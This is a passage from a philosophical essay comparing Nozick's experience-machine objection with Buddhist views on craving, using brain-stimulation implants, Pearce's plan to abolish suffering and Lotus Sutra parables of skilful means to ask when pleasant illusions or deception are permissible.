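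The two accounts also explain the strength of craving differently. Berridge argues that repeated rewards or drugs can make the brain more sensitive to the cues that go with them. A Buddhist would say Ruth craves because she mistakes a passing experience for something that could satisfy her permanently. These explanations may be compatible, but they imply different remedies. If sensitization causes her craving, Ruth could fully understand impermanence and still reach for the dial.

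### Fixing the feeling instead of the situation

Kaj Sotala, who writes about meditation and psychology on the forum LessWrong, describes taṇhā, or craving, in a way that is easier to apply to electrodes. He treats it as an urge to fix how one feels rather than the situation the feeling is about. If Ruth has a toothache, she can go to the dentist because her tooth is rotting, which requires no craving. Craving is her urge simply to make the unpleasantness stop, which she could satisfy just as well by avoiding thinking about her teeth. Sotala compares this to wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure directly and bypassing the things that normally cause it.

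If this is right, a stimulator provides exactly what people crave. When loneliness prompts Ruth to ring her sister, it serves a purpose. With a dial, she can remove the loneliness without ringing anyone, and each time she does, she gets less practice at dealing with whatever made her lonely. The habit would damage her relationships even if all her beliefs about them were true. In this case, the habit Buddhists object to leads to the same loss that worries Nozick.

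Sotala's account comes from his own reflection and meditation, and the patients can't confirm it. It also doesn't fit every case. The woman in the 1986 case first got her electrode for chronic pain that nothing else relieved, and in such a case the feeling itself is the problem. The same may be true of some depressions. A doctor who refused all direct relief because patients should fix their circumstances would be cruel, and a Buddhist has no reason to agree with him, since a person can take a painkiller without craving it. The account applies better to how Ruth handles her loneliness, which carries information about her life that she could act on.

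### Inglis's world of pure pleasure

Some philosophers have used brain stimulation to improve on Nozick's argument. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that the tank is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure. Someone in the tank has a rich life full of apparent opportunities, including the chance to pursue truth or beauty. People who choose the tank may be attracted by that life and its opportunities, so they need not be hedonists.

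Inglis therefore removed the virtual world. Her machine produces only a constant high, like that of heroin, and in her story every sentient being is connected to one. She asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inglis concludes that most people find hedonism inadequate, as Nozick assumed.

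She connects everyone so that nobody has to stay out to look after others. The encyclopedia objects that this may encourage moral judgements instead of preventing them, because people tend to think that moral rules, unlike advice about one's own good, apply to everyone. Her question, "Is this a good future that we should desire?", adds to the difficulty because it is about the world. Someone could answer no because art and science would end, or because it seems wrong to connect animals and children who have not agreed, and still think that each individual in the machines was doing well.

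The encyclopedia also suggests that respondents may have failed to imagine the machine properly. Some may have expected it to be boring, although nobody can be bored while feeling nothing but bliss. Others may have been disgusted by the idea of a world of people on something like heroin. The point about boredom seems fair. Disgust is harder to dismiss as a mistake, since these respondents may think that such people have lost nearly everything that makes a life worth living.

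The 5.3% is far below the share who chose Hindriks and Douven's pill, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so we can conclude little from the size of the gap. Neither the pill nor Inglis's machine deceives anyone, but people in her machine do nothing. At most, the comparison suggests that people can object strongly to pleasure without deception when it replaces everything else.

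The subtitle of her paper asks whether the machine amounts to suicide or nirvana. The machine isn't nirvana in the Buddhist sense, because a constant high need not end craving or ignorance.

### How the two objections judge an electrode

Suppose Ruth's doctor offers her three settings on a brain stimulator. At the lowest she is as cheerful as most people, at the middle one she is happier than almost anyone she knows, and at the highest she sits in a chair, visibly blissful.

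Nozick's complaint about lost contact with reality hardly applies at any setting. The worry about whether her feelings fit her circumstances is strongest at the highest setting, where she would be just as blissful after learning that her sister is ill.

Most of the Western objection therefore rests on agency. The woman in the 1986 case shows how much agency a real person can lose through brain stimulation. At the lowest setting, however, the same reasoning may favour the electrode. A severely depressed person can often do very little, and she gains agency if the current lets her get out of bed and see her friends.

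A further difficulty is that stimulation can change what a person wants as well as how much she does. The man who became hypersexual at three volts may have been very active, but it is doubtful whether he was acting on his own wishes. A physical cause alone doesn't make a wish foreign to us, since hormones and coffee affect our wishes too. Whether the person accepts the wish when she thinks about it seems more relevant. The woman who begged her family to take the stimulator away rejected her wish to use it, at least some of the time, but acted on it anyway.

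A Buddhist is likely to be most suspicious of the middle setting, where Nozick has least to say. On the Buddhist account, Ruth's pleasure there may still lead her to crave more. Doctors could test this by giving willing patients limited control over their own current and following them for a year or two, to see whether those who felt the most pleasure asked for the largest increases, and whether delays upset them more over time. Some patients would need electrodes that produced pleasure without directly stimulating wanting, since otherwise doctors couldn't tell whether pleasure itself led to craving. If these patients stayed happy at the same setting and didn't mind missing a day, the Buddhist objection to stimulation would be much weaker.

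Schlaepfer's patients provide a little evidence for that side, since he saw none of the excitement one might expect from Mayberg's warning. But they were severely ill, their doctors controlled the settings, and a person can feel craving without being hypomanic.

A stimulator can record how often Ruth presses the button, as the one in the narcolepsy case did sixty years ago. That count gives her doctor more evidence than her assurance that she has never felt better. But it would measure wanting, and she might press often because of craving or recurring pain, so the doctor would still have to ask her why she pressed.

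## A device that removes craving too

Ruth's doctor could look for craving by counting how often she pressed the button on her stimulator. Now suppose an implant keeps her content for the rest of her life, with no button presses to count, and also stops her craving. She enjoys pleasant things without wanting them to last, and she feels pain without struggling against it. She still eats, works and makes plans, because the implant doesn't affect her ordinary motivation.

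An implant that also removed craving would be the hardest case for the craving-and-ignorance objection, because a Buddhist could no longer object that the pleasure makes Ruth want more. No such implant exists, and nobody knows whether an engineer could separate craving from motivation that cleanly.

A simple model in Goodman's *Buddhism, Naturalism, and the Pursuit of Happiness* (2014) shows how the implant differs from a palace. Each person has an "acceptance window", the range of conditions she is willing to accept. When conditions fall outside it, she fights her experience and suffers. We can make her more content either by improving her conditions or by widening her window. The king improved his son's conditions, and Nozick's tank improves Ruth's. Buddhist practice widens the window, and Goodman suggests that complete awakening would widen it to include every possible experience. The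 implant widens the window too, so a Buddhist can't dismiss it as just another source of pleasant things.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce proposed something close to this implant in *The hedonistic imperative* (1995), which sets out a three-stage plan to end suffering. The first stage would strengthen the brain's dopamine system by adding neurons and weakening the feedback that restrains it. The second would enhance serotonin, a chemical messenger associated with calm. The third would use gene therapy to permanently remove the genetic basis of suffering. If Berridge is right about wanting and liking, the first stage is risky, because extra dopamine might make people want more without enjoying more.

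Pearce compares his plan with Buddhism in a later essay, *Buddhism vs. Utilitarianism* (2015). He shares the Buddhist aim of ending suffering but thinks that only biotechnology can achieve it. He argues that natural selection favoured a capacity for misery because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread. Primate mothers who were anxious and attached to their children left more descendants than calmer mothers. Meditation may bring some relief, but it can't change the genes that set a person's usual mood, so even devout Buddhists have pain and sorrow. He admits that technology has a poor record so far, since people today seem no happier on average than their ancestors on the savannah.

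This may explain why people crave, but it doesn't show how much training can change that. Evolution probably gave us a fear of snakes too, and some people lose it with practice. Pearce's remark about devout Buddhists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training is supposed to remove the grief people add to pain, not the pain itself.

Pearce is more persuasive about desire. He says that people with the strongest and most varied appetites tend to be the least unhappy, while people who lose their desires are often depressed. He grants that Buddhists have a different loss of desire in mind. But his point should worry anyone designing the implant, because an apathetic patient would also stop asking for more, and her doctor might mistake her apathy for freedom from craving.

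The implant goes further than Pearce wants. He would let people keep their desires, and writes that once heartbreak is genetically impossible, "it will be safe to follow one's heart's desire without limit". His future therefore resembles a perfect palace, where people crave as much as ever but never suffer for it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes his hope for minds that run on "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would presumably still feel better or worse as events went well or badly, but they would never be miserable. This partly meets Nozick's demand that feelings fit the facts. Someone whose friend fell ill would be less happy, but not distressed.

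Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares resistance to Pearce's plan with early resistance to anaesthetics. Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century American professor of obstetrics, called labour pains "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". Pearce thinks defences of emotional pain may one day sound just as quaint. The comparison also raises a problem for Buddhists. If craving is simply a cause of suffering, a drug that stops it is a medicine, and it would be strange to insist that patients meditate to earn their relief.

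### Is Buddhism a guide to wireheading?

Some people think that Buddhists have wanted something like this implant all along. In *Peanut Butter*, the blogger Jacob interviewed a meditator called deluks917, who told him that "Authentic Buddhism is basically a guide to wireheading." On this view, a strict Buddhist who becomes a monk, meditates all day and eats one bowl of rice has found a way to be very happy. Nirvana replaces the swings between pleasure and suffering with a steady mood that is better than nothing. A wireheading device could do far better by keeping him always as happy as he is in his best moments.

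Jacob didn't think he would accept such a device, and said this was also why he had little interest in reaching nirvana. He believes his ties to his sense of self cause his suffering, but he isn't sure he wants to cut them. This is closer to Nozick's concern with being someone than to anything in the early Buddhist texts.

In his claim, the interviewee treats the monk's good mood as the whole purpose of his practice. But in a comment below the interview, the interviewee adds that meditation is also practice at seeing parts of reality clearly. If so, a monk and a person with an implant might feel the same but understand different things.

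### Four equally happy people

With the implant, we can consider craving and deception separately. Imagine four people who are all equally happy.

| Person | Situation | Contact-and-agency objection | Craving-and-ignorance objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Craves, and is deceived in Nozick's tank | Applies fully | Applies fully |
| Omar | Craves, and knows his real situation | Hardly applies | Applies fully |
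| Nina | Has the implant, and is deceived in Nozick's tank | Applies fully | Applies only to any remaining ignorance |
| Samuel | Has the implant, and knows his real situation | Applies only if his feelings no longer fit events | Applies only to any remaining ignorance |

Omar has had Pearce's gene therapy. He writes real novels, has real friends and wants a larger audience for each book, but stays cheerful when he doesn't get one. Nozick would find little to object to in his life. A Buddhist would compare him to the leper at the pit of embers, although it is hard to say what harm Omar's craving does if it never hurts him.

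Nina believes she has a close friend. She enjoys the friend's company without clinging to it, and she would not be devastated if the friend moved away. But the friend does not exist, so Nozick's objection applies as strongly to her life as to Ruth's. Nozick would think Omar better off than Nina, while a Buddhist who cares mainly about craving would think the opposite.

The case of the arahant who wakes up in a tank shows that being wrong about a friend is not ignorance in the Buddhist sense. But Nina may be ignorant in that sense too, because her implant stops craving, possibly without correcting the mistakes that usually lead to it. She could still believe that her friend is a lasting source of satisfaction, even though she no longer craves.

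Samuel knows about his implant. He works as a nurse and has lunch with his sister on Sundays, so he is in contact with reality and does things in it. Nozick could still be troubled that Samuel would be just as content on the day of his sister's funeral. But then he should also be troubled by an arahant, who does not grieve either. Nozick could say that grief is the fitting response to a death, and that someone who cannot feel it is failing to respond to what has happened. The two objections conflict here, because the Buddhist wants to lose the capacity for grief and Nozick would want to keep it.

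### Will the craving come back?

A Buddhist can reply that the implant removes craving but not the ignorance that causes it, and that craving will return as long as ignorance remains. Harris quotes the Tibetan commentator Tsong-kha-pa, who says that even when we feel no pain, sufferings are "just on the verge of arising" because the tendencies behind them are still there. If the implant's battery failed, Samuel might start craving again the same day.

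Ignorance may cause other trouble in the meantime. On Harris's account, anger and jealousy grow from ignorance and craving together. Samuel may no longer crave praise, but if he still believes in a lasting self that people can insult, he may go on taking offence. The engineers would then have to add separate fixes for anger and jealousy, whereas understanding is supposed to deal with craving, anger and jealousy at once.

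These are practical reasons to prefer understanding, and doctors could partly test them by switching off willing patients' implants for a day. But the causal reply is a prediction, and the implant might prove it wrong. Even if craving can't arise without ignorance, ignorance may not always produce craving. The implant could block that step for sixty years, and with the right additions it could block anger and jealousy too. Samuel's ignorance would then never make him suffer, unless he is reborn without the implant.

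### Does freedom include understanding?

A constitutive reply holds that freedom consists partly in understanding, so contentment without understanding is not freedom, however long it lasts. The philosopher Owen Flanagan makes a related point in *Can a Naturalistic Buddhism Make You Happy?* A person who takes an aspirin for a headache is no longer suffering, but Flanagan asks whether she is happy. He thinks traditions such as Buddhism offer ways to flourish, and that flourishing involves good relationships with other beings, which are not inside anyone's head.

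Someone who gives the constitutive reply can accept that Samuel is content. Goodman distinguishes contentment, in the sense of accepting one's experience, from a fuller Buddhist well-being that requires virtues. He discusses Flanagan's "normative exclusion thesis", according to which good feelings don't count if someone produces them in a morally unacceptable way. Goodman thinks this thesis applies straightforwardly to fuller well-being but less easily to contentment. Using an implant need not be immoral, but a Buddhist can still use Goodman's distinction to say that Samuel is content without the wisdom that fuller well-being requires.

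The reply therefore depends on how wisdom relates to well-being. Flanagan describes the Buddhist goal as a tranquil state of mind "caused or constituted" by wisdom, virtue and mindfulness. Finnigan (2014), in *Examining the Bodhisattva's Brain*, points out a problem with this wording. If wisdom only causes the tranquil state, its value may lie entirely in producing that state, and an implant that produced it would do just as well. If wisdom is part of the goal, nothing can replace it. But Abhidharma thinkers can't easily say that wisdom is really part of a good life, because they accept causes, but not wholes, as real.

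Finnigan considers two ways around this and finds difficulties with both. One is to say that flourishing is the function of the virtues, much as biologists say an organ has a function. That would make the relation a kind of causation, which the Abhidharma allows. But it would not help much against the implant, because an artificial device can sometimes perform an organ's function, as a mechanical heart does.

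The other way follows the Madhyamaka school, which goes back to Nāgārjuna. He denied that even dharmas exist independently, and on one reading he held that causes are only conventionally real. If so, causes are no more real than wholes, and a Buddhist can say that wisdom is conventionally part of a good life. This view suits the constitutive reply better, but it requires giving up the Abhidharma account of what exists.

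Flanagan raises a different doubt in *Buddhism and the Scientific Image* (2014). He suspects that meditation may work more by inducing the belief that there is no self than by revealing that there is none. If he is right, the monk is in much the same position as someone whose implant gives him the belief directly. A Buddhist then needs to explain what the monk has that Samuel lacks, without just pointing out that the monk got his belief by meditating.

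This is partly because understanding involves more than agreeing with a sentence. Goodman says no Buddhist thinks that merely professing the doctrine of no-self stops people from being selfish, because their instinctive sense of self survives. An implant that made Samuel sincerely believe that everything passes could leave this instinct untouched. If he understood impermanence, we would expect him to notice his own feelings passing, apply the idea to new situations and explain his earlier mistakes.

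An implant might also help him do these things, perhaps by making it easier to watch his own mind. It would then be odd to deny that he understood, just as we don't deny that a student who drank coffee while learning algebra understands it. The constitutive reply is an objection to contentment without understanding, and it applies as much to a monk who has learned only to feel calm as to Samuel.

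### How close this comes to Nozick

Suppose that a monk has understood impermanence, while Samuel only feels that he has, and that their lives feel exactly alike. According to the constitutive reply, the monk is free and Samuel isn't. If this makes the monk better off, two lives can feel the same but differ in how good they are. Crisp and Lin argued for this conclusion when they compared a real life with its copy in a machine.

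A Buddhist who gives this reply therefore can't hold a mental-state theory, even one that values only a mind free of craving and suffering, because on that theory the monk and Samuel are equally well off. If she tries to keep the theory by saying that understanding is valuable only because it ends craving, she could rely only on the causal reply and its prediction, since the implant has already ended Samuel's craving.

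She still differs from Nozick over which truths matter. The truths she has in mind are general, such as that feelings pass and that no lasting self owns them, and they hold inside the tank as well as outside it. If Nina came to understand them there, the constitutive reply would give no grounds for objecting to her life, even though she was still wrong about having a friend. Nozick thinks that mistake matters a great deal. He also wants Nina to act on the world outside her mind, which understanding impermanence does not require.

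The Buddhist and Nozick also object to different faults. Nina's belief in her friend is false. If an implant gave Samuel a belief in impermanence, his belief would be true, assuming Buddhists are right, but he would hold it without understanding it, like a pupil who has copied the correct answer. The Buddhist thus asks for a deeper grasp of fewer truths. She chooses these truths because people who fail to grasp them usually suffer, whereas Nozick thinks contact with reality matters whether or not it relieves suffering.

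### Being content while others suffer

Mahāyāna Buddhists can object to the implant for other people's sake. Their ideal is the bodhisattva, who works to free all beings from suffering. Goodman translates a passage from a work by Śāntideva in which a bodhisattva loves all beings as a leading merchant might love his only child, "with a love that goes down to the marrow". Harris notes that many Mahāyāna texts describe bodhisattvas feeling mental pain because others suffer. If the implant kept Samuel perfectly content beside a neighbour in agony, he would fall short of this ideal.

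How serious this is depends on whether Samuel still helps others. The meditator whom Jacob interviewed worries constantly that AI will destroy the world, which makes him suffer, but he thinks his caring probably reduces suffering overall. Other people help without distress, as a calm surgeon does. Goodman describes selfless people as responding to events spontaneously and skilfully, which doesn't seem to require anguish. The compassion reply is therefore strong against an implant that makes Samuel indifferent, which a bad government might want, but much weaker against one that leaves his concern for others intact. Pearce expects that biotechnology could increase compassion as well as happiness.

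Someone could also turn the reply against meditation. Jacob argues that when people solve a problem instead of meditating it away, they also help those who don't meditate. A Mahāyāna Buddhist would presumably agree that a monk who practises only for his own peace has the same fault as an indifferent Samuel.

The reply may be that Samuel, like the mother who stays out of the tank for her children, has a moral reason to refuse the implant that doesn't depend on his own well-being. Goodman argues that for Mahāyāna Buddhists, the welfare of all beings ultimately justifies the path, and that it is a fortunate coincidence if the path also makes the person following it happy. On this view, compassion could require Samuel to give up something that would be good for him.

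Some Buddhists could say instead that compassion is part of living well, so Samuel is himself worse off if he stops caring. That would bring them closer to Nozick again, because Nina's kindness in the tank helps nobody, even if she is as kind as Samuel. The causal and constitutive replies don't give a Buddhist a reason to mind that Nina's friend doesn't exist, but compassion does.

Pearce wants to end suffering in all sentient life, so his plan would eventually leave no suffering beings to neglect. Ludwig Raal, who interviewed him, describes him as a negative utilitarian, which means roughly that he puts reducing suffering ahead of adding happiness. Goodman sees important similarities between Śāntideva's ethics and classical utilitarianism. A bodhisattva who found that the implant worked might therefore feel obliged to hand it out, starting with the people in most pain. She might refuse one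 herself until she was sure it would not make her less able to help others. Once nobody was suffering, compassion would no longer give her a reason to refuse, though she could still object that people with the implant did not understand why they were at peace.

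## Illusions a Buddha offers: the conjured city and the promised nymphs

A bodhisattva who wants to free people from craving has to keep them on the path until they are free. In several Buddhist texts, a buddha or his stand-in does this with a pleasant illusion. A Buddhist who objects to Ruth's tank therefore has to explain how its pleasant deception differs from these illusions.

### A city that vanishes

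In Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, a translation of one of the most popular Mahāyāna scriptures, the Buddha describes travellers on a dangerous road that leads to a great treasure. The road is five hundred yojanas long (a yojana is several miles). The travellers become exhausted and frightened and tell their guide that they want to turn back. He pities them because they would lose the treasure, so three hundred yojanas along the road he conjures up a city with gardens, ponds and tall towers, and tells them to rest there. They go in, believing that their hardships are over. Once they have rested, he makes the city vanish and tells them that the treasure is near and that he made the city only to let them rest.

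The Buddha says he has done the same to his own disciples. He had taught them to aim for nirvana, the Sanskrit word for nibbāna, and told those who reached it that they had done all they had to do. Now he tells them that it was a resting place on the way to becoming buddhas. He says they would have been too discouraged to set out if he had told them at the start how long the road was. This departs from the early discourses, which treat an arahant's freedom from craving as the goal of the whole path. Theravāda Buddhists, who follow those discourses, do not accept the claim.

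Buddhists call the guide's trick skilful means (upāya). The term covers any teaching or device that a teacher adapts to a listener's capacity in order to lead them towards awakening. Most skilful means involve no deception, as when a teacher gives a beginner a simple exercise and saves the philosophy for later. The difficulty comes when a teacher says something literally untrue.

### Did the father lie?

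An earlier chapter of Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra* is about a rich old man whose large, rotting house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He is strong enough to carry them, but the house has only one narrow door and he is afraid they will fall. So he tells them the truth, that the house is burning and they must run. They don't know what a fire is, and they keep running about and looking at him. He then tells them that three kinds of cart are waiting outside, drawn by a sheep, a deer and an ox, and that they can have whatever they want. They push past each other to get out. When they ask for the carts, he gives each of them a better one, a tall jewelled carriage drawn by a white ox.

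The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived his children. Śāriputra says he did not, because the children escaped with their lives and received marvellous toys. Śāriputra adds that even if the father had given them no cart at all, he would not have deceived them, because he had already decided to save them by skilful means. The Buddha agrees and says that he tells no lies either. He compares the children to people who amuse themselves while old age, illness and death approach. The three carts stand for three Buddhist paths, which he taught separately before revealing that there is only one, the path to buddhahood.

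Śāriputra's first reason shows at most that the father kept his promise, since a man who promises a sheep cart and delivers a carriage has arguably done more than he said he would. But the father also told the children that three kinds of cart were already outside, and nothing in the story suggests that they were. In the verse version, he has the carriages made after the children ask for them.

The second reason makes deception depend on motive. But if someone falsely tells a murderer that his intended victim has left town, we normally say that she lied for a good reason, not that she didn't lie. In the translation given by The Zen Gateway (2021), Śāriputra says that the father "is not guilty of falsehood". This is easier to accept if he means only that nobody should blame the father.

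Goodman reads the sutra roughly this way in a later article, *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra* (2011), taking it to permit deceiving people for their own benefit. He notes that the father in the story deceives small children who cannot understand their danger, which few people would object to, whereas the Buddha deceives adults. Goodman thinks Mahāyāna Buddhists could treat the two cases alike because they believed that ordinary adults are deeply irrational about their own lives.

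Scholars also disagree about who may use such means. Gene Reeves, in *Appropriate Means as the Ethics of the Lotus Sutra* (1998), reads the stories as advice to everyone to be inventive in helping others. Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), separates the skilful means of ordinary Buddhists, who keep the moral rules, from the deeds of buddhas and very advanced bodhisattvas, who sometimes break the rules in the scriptures. He does not think anyone else should take those deeds as a model.

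### Five hundred nymphs

In the early discourse *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, the Buddha's half-brother Nanda, a monk, announces that he is going back to ordinary life. He can't stop thinking about a girl who, with her hair half combed, looked up as he was leaving home and told him to hurry back. The Buddha takes him by the arm to a heaven where five hundred "dove-footed nymphs" attend the king of the gods. Nanda says that beside them the girl looks like a mutilated monkey. The Buddha guarantees him all five hundred, and Nanda says that in that case he will enjoy the monk's life.

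The other monks hear about this and start calling Nanda a hired hand. Ashamed, he goes off to practise alone and becomes an arahant. When he releases the Buddha from the promise, the Buddha replies that it ended as soon as Nanda's mind was free of clinging.

Aśvaghoṣa tells the story at much greater length in *Handsome Nanda*, where the woman is Nanda's wife, Sundarī. In *Canto 10*, the sight of the nymphs makes Nanda's craving far worse. He says a mild passion used to toast him and now a blaze is roasting him. Aśvaghoṣa explains that the Buddha intended this, and compares the Buddha to a man who puts soda ash on dirty clothes, which makes them dirtier before it gets them clean, and to a healer who aggravates an illness to draw it out. Wisdom Library's *The Great Chronicle of Buddhas* gives a similar defence, in which a physician first gives the patient an oily medicine that strengthens his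 symptoms, and then an emetic.

Aśvaghoṣa also compares the nymphs to a loud noise that drowns out a quiet one. They displace Nanda's longing for his wife but leave him with a greater longing for them, so he still needs the emetic. Another monk, Ānanda, supplies it in Canto 11, by which time Nanda has lost his good looks from longing and restraint. Ānanda tells him that he is like someone who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder so that he can sit on it. He adds that nobody stays in heaven. The gods find their garlands withering, begin to sweat, and fall back to earth lamenting, like prisoners whose bail has run out.

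Nanda had assumed that heaven was permanent. In Canto 12 he is shocked to learn that it isn't, gives up the nymphs and the guarantee, and asks the Buddha to teach him. His practice finally succeeds in Canto 17.

The Buddha may not be showing Nanda an illusion. In both versions the nymphs exist, and he could presumably have kept his promise. The commentary printed with *Canto 10* calls the vision of heaven "a convenient fiction", but it also finds second meanings in the guarantee. The Sanskrit verb that seems to promise Nanda sex with the nymphs could mean only that he will live in harmony with them. Even if that is right, the Buddha knew which meaning Nanda would hear. He also mentioned "ageless women" among the rewards of practice and said nothing about the fall from heaven that comes afterwards. He let Nanda go on mistakenly believing that the pleasure would last and would satisfy him.

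### Four conditions on a permissible illusion

The stories suggest four conditions under which a buddha may use an illusion, though none of these texts contains a rule for this. The illusion must be temporary, and it must help the person towards release from craving. The person must either learn the truth or outgrow the illusion. Whoever offers it must see the situation clearly and want nothing from it.

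| Condition | Conjured city | Burning house | Nanda's nymphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Yes, the guide dissolves it | Yes, the children soon get outside | Yes, but only because Nanda changes his mind |
| Serves release from craving | Only in the Buddha's explanation of the story | Only in the Buddha's explanation of the story | Yes, after making the craving worse |
| Disclosed or outgrown | Yes, the guide discloses it | No, the father never explains | Yes, Nanda outgrows it |
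| Offered with clear sight and no self-interest | Apparently | The father sees clearly but wants his children back | Yes, if the Buddha is what the texts claim |

The condition about craving causes the most trouble. If the parables are read literally, the travellers want treasure throughout, the children want toy carts throughout, and the father rewards the children with bigger carts. Their desires stand for a wish to escape suffering only once the Buddha explains what the treasure and the carts represent.

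Nanda's story is the only one in which someone's craving ends, but the method is dangerous. If nobody had mocked him or told him about the fall from heaven, he might have gone on practising for the nymphs until he died. The leper at his pit of embers also finds relief in something that makes his condition worse, but nobody is using the embers to cure him. Anyone who provokes a craving in order to end it has to make sure that the person also receives the part of the treatment that ends it.

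The father fails the disclosure condition because he never tells his children that he made up the three carts. The Buddha does tell Śāriputra that the three paths were really one, but the delay hurt Śāriputra, who says he had reproached himself day and night, believing he had missed the higher path. A temporary illusion can therefore still cause a good deal of grief.

It is too strict to demand that whoever offers the illusion want nothing from it. The father is overjoyed to have his children safe, and nobody would blame him for that. It would be enough to require that he gain nothing at their expense. The king who shut the prince in a palace fails even this weaker condition, because he wanted to keep his heir. He fails the other conditions too, since he meant the pleasures to last, used them to strengthen his son's attachments and hid the truth for as long as he could.

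The conditions also leave out third parties. Sundarī loses her husband, and the Buddha never asks her about it. Linda Covill, who translated the poem, calls it "an unashamed piece of proselytism", so we should not expect Aśvaghoṣa to put her case as strongly as the Buddha's.

The 1974 version of Nozick's tank meets some of the conditions, because its breaks make each illusion temporary and let Ruth learn the truth about it. But she then chooses another programme, whereas the travellers leave the conjured city for good. The 1989 version has no breaks. Its suppliers may want nothing from her, but they do nothing to release her from craving.

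The Lotus Sutra also contains a pleasant illusion that the Buddha plainly thinks is bad. In listing the punishments for people who disparage the sutra, he says they will always be in hell, but "they will feel as if they were playing in a pleasure garden." He counts this illusion as part of the punishment, presumably because people who feel at home in hell will never try to get out. A hedonist would think the illusion spared them from the punishment.

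### Medicine for a dead child

The Buddha would not give Kisā Gotamī the comfort she asked for. According to a Pali commentary on the Dhammapada, a collection of early Buddhist verses, her only son died when he was just old enough to walk. She had never seen death before, and she carried his body from house to house asking for medicine. People told her she was out of her mind, but someone sent her to the Buddha. He said he knew of a medicine and told her to bring him some mustard seed from a house where nobody had ever died.

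Every household had mustard seed, but all of them had lost someone. Eventually she understood, left her son's body in the forest and returned to the Buddha without the seed. She became a nun and later an arahant.

If the Buddha could take Nanda to heaven, he could presumably have conjured a living child for Kisā Gotamī. But that illusion would have failed the conditions. It would have had to last for the rest of her life or bereave her again, and it would have strengthened the attachment tormenting her. Simulations of the dead face the same difficulty. The conjured city gave the travellers the rest they needed to reach their destination and hid nothing they had to face on the way, whereas a conjured child would have hidden the death that Kisā Gotamī needed to face.

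When the Buddha says he knows of a medicine, he lets her go on hoping that her son can be cured. Her neighbours had already told her the plain truth, and it worked no better than the father's shouts about the fire. The errand is therefore a skilful means too, and it arguably meets the four conditions better than the other stories do. Her false hope lasts only as long as the errand, the errand is aimed at her grief, she finds out the truth for herself, and the Buddha gains nothing by sending her.

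### What the contact-and-agency objection finds wrong

Nozick wants people to be right about their situation, so he can fault the guide even though the travellers come to no harm. They think they have arrived, but they are resting in a wilderness with two fifths of the road still to go. Much of the good the city does them may not depend on this mistake, though. If they can sleep in its beds and drink from its ponds, they really rest, just as people in Chalmers's virtual world really talk to each other. A critic could ask why the guide didn't offer to conjure a city for the night and tell them what it was. The guide never finds out whether they would have been too frightened to sleep in a city they knew was unreal.

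The parable of the burning house separates contact with reality from agency. If the father had carried his children out, they would have believed nothing false, but he would have moved them by force. Instead he lies, and they run out by themselves for a reason he has invented. The Buddha says that he holds back his own powers just as the father held back his strength, and relies on wisdom and skilful means.

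Someone who shares Nozick's view could accept either method in a fire. Contact with reality is one good thing in a life, and a child who dies at six will have very little of it, so a minute's false belief is worth accepting to save the child. Unlike Śāriputra, they would still count the false belief as bad, and so would have a reason to prefer the truth whenever telling it would work.

Nanda loses more. In the poem he becomes a monk after the Buddha hands him his bowl and draws him away from home. The title of *Canto 5* means that Nanda "is caused to go forth", and according to the commentary there, the shaving of his head banishes all joy for him. The Buddha then gives him a reason to stay that the Buddha himself considers bad. Nobody else can meditate for Nanda, so his eventual success is a real achievement. But he spends part of his life working for something his teacher expects him to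 give up.

Nanda is still much better off than the deceived businessman, because his teacher misleads him for his own good and he finds out. He also approves of the result, which is some evidence that the Buddha did right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the practice changed what Nanda wanted. If he had received the nymphs while he still craved them, he would have approved of that too.

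Nozick would object least to the errand for mustard seed. Kisā Gotamī acts for herself, meets real people and learns the fact that matters most to her. The errand satisfies both objections because the truth about her son also frees her from clinging to him.

### Is it cruel to refuse?

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse whether his son is coming, and she knows the son has refused. If she says yes, the man will die happy within the hour. Her lie would be temporary, and she would gain nothing from it. But it would not help release him from craving, and he would never learn the truth or outgrow the lie. The four conditions therefore imply that she should not lie to him, which may seem cruel.

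A Buddhist can answer that the conditions don't rule out comfort. The nurse can hold the man's hand, give him morphine and say truthfully that she will stay with him. She can also talk about happier days with his son. The conditions apply only when she would have to deceive him. People often exaggerate how much good a lie will do because lying is easier than sitting with someone who is sad.

This answer covers many cases but perhaps not all. If the man keeps asking and nothing else calms him, he no longer has time to make the progress that the condition about craving requires. A Buddhist who believes in rebirth may think that his state of mind at death matters a great deal, though it isn't clear whether that is a reason to tell him the truth or to lie. For anyone else, it seems better to treat the conditions as describing when an illusion helps someone along the path. A lie that meets none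 of them might still be the kindest thing left to do, but the nurse would then be acting out of ordinary mercy and should not think of it as skilful means.

### Who may conjure a city?

If a good motive turns a lie into something else, anyone who claims to be wise and kind can excuse their lies as skilful means. Śāriputra sees a version of this danger when he first hears that the nirvana he has reached is not the real one, and wonders whether Māra, the tempter in Buddhist stories, is impersonating the Buddha. He decides it cannot be Māra, because the Buddha teaches the real path and Māra does not, but this test only works if he already knows which path is real.

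The rest of the chapter adds to the worry. People who reject the sutra go to hell and are then reborn as dogs, snakes and worse, and the Buddha warns Śāriputra not to teach it to those with little wisdom. A modern group that deceived its members for their own good, threatened anyone who doubted it and kept its teaching from critics would alarm most people.

Some of the four conditions protect better than others. An outsider can check whether an illusion has an end date and whether the recipient has learned the truth by then. The teacher could even tell a third person the truth in advance, and that person would reveal it if the teacher did not. It is much harder to check whether the illusion is reducing someone's craving, or whether the person offering it sees clearly and wants nothing. A manipulator will claim both, and may sincerely believe it. We could also require the teacher to try the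 truth first and lie only after it has failed, as the father does in the parable of the burning house.

Goodman thinks some spiritual teachers may deceive students for the students' own benefit, but that politicians are not qualified to hold such power. Keown's reading is stricter in practice. If only buddhas and very advanced bodhisattvas may break the rules, and nobody can show that they are one, nobody can use these stories as an excuse.

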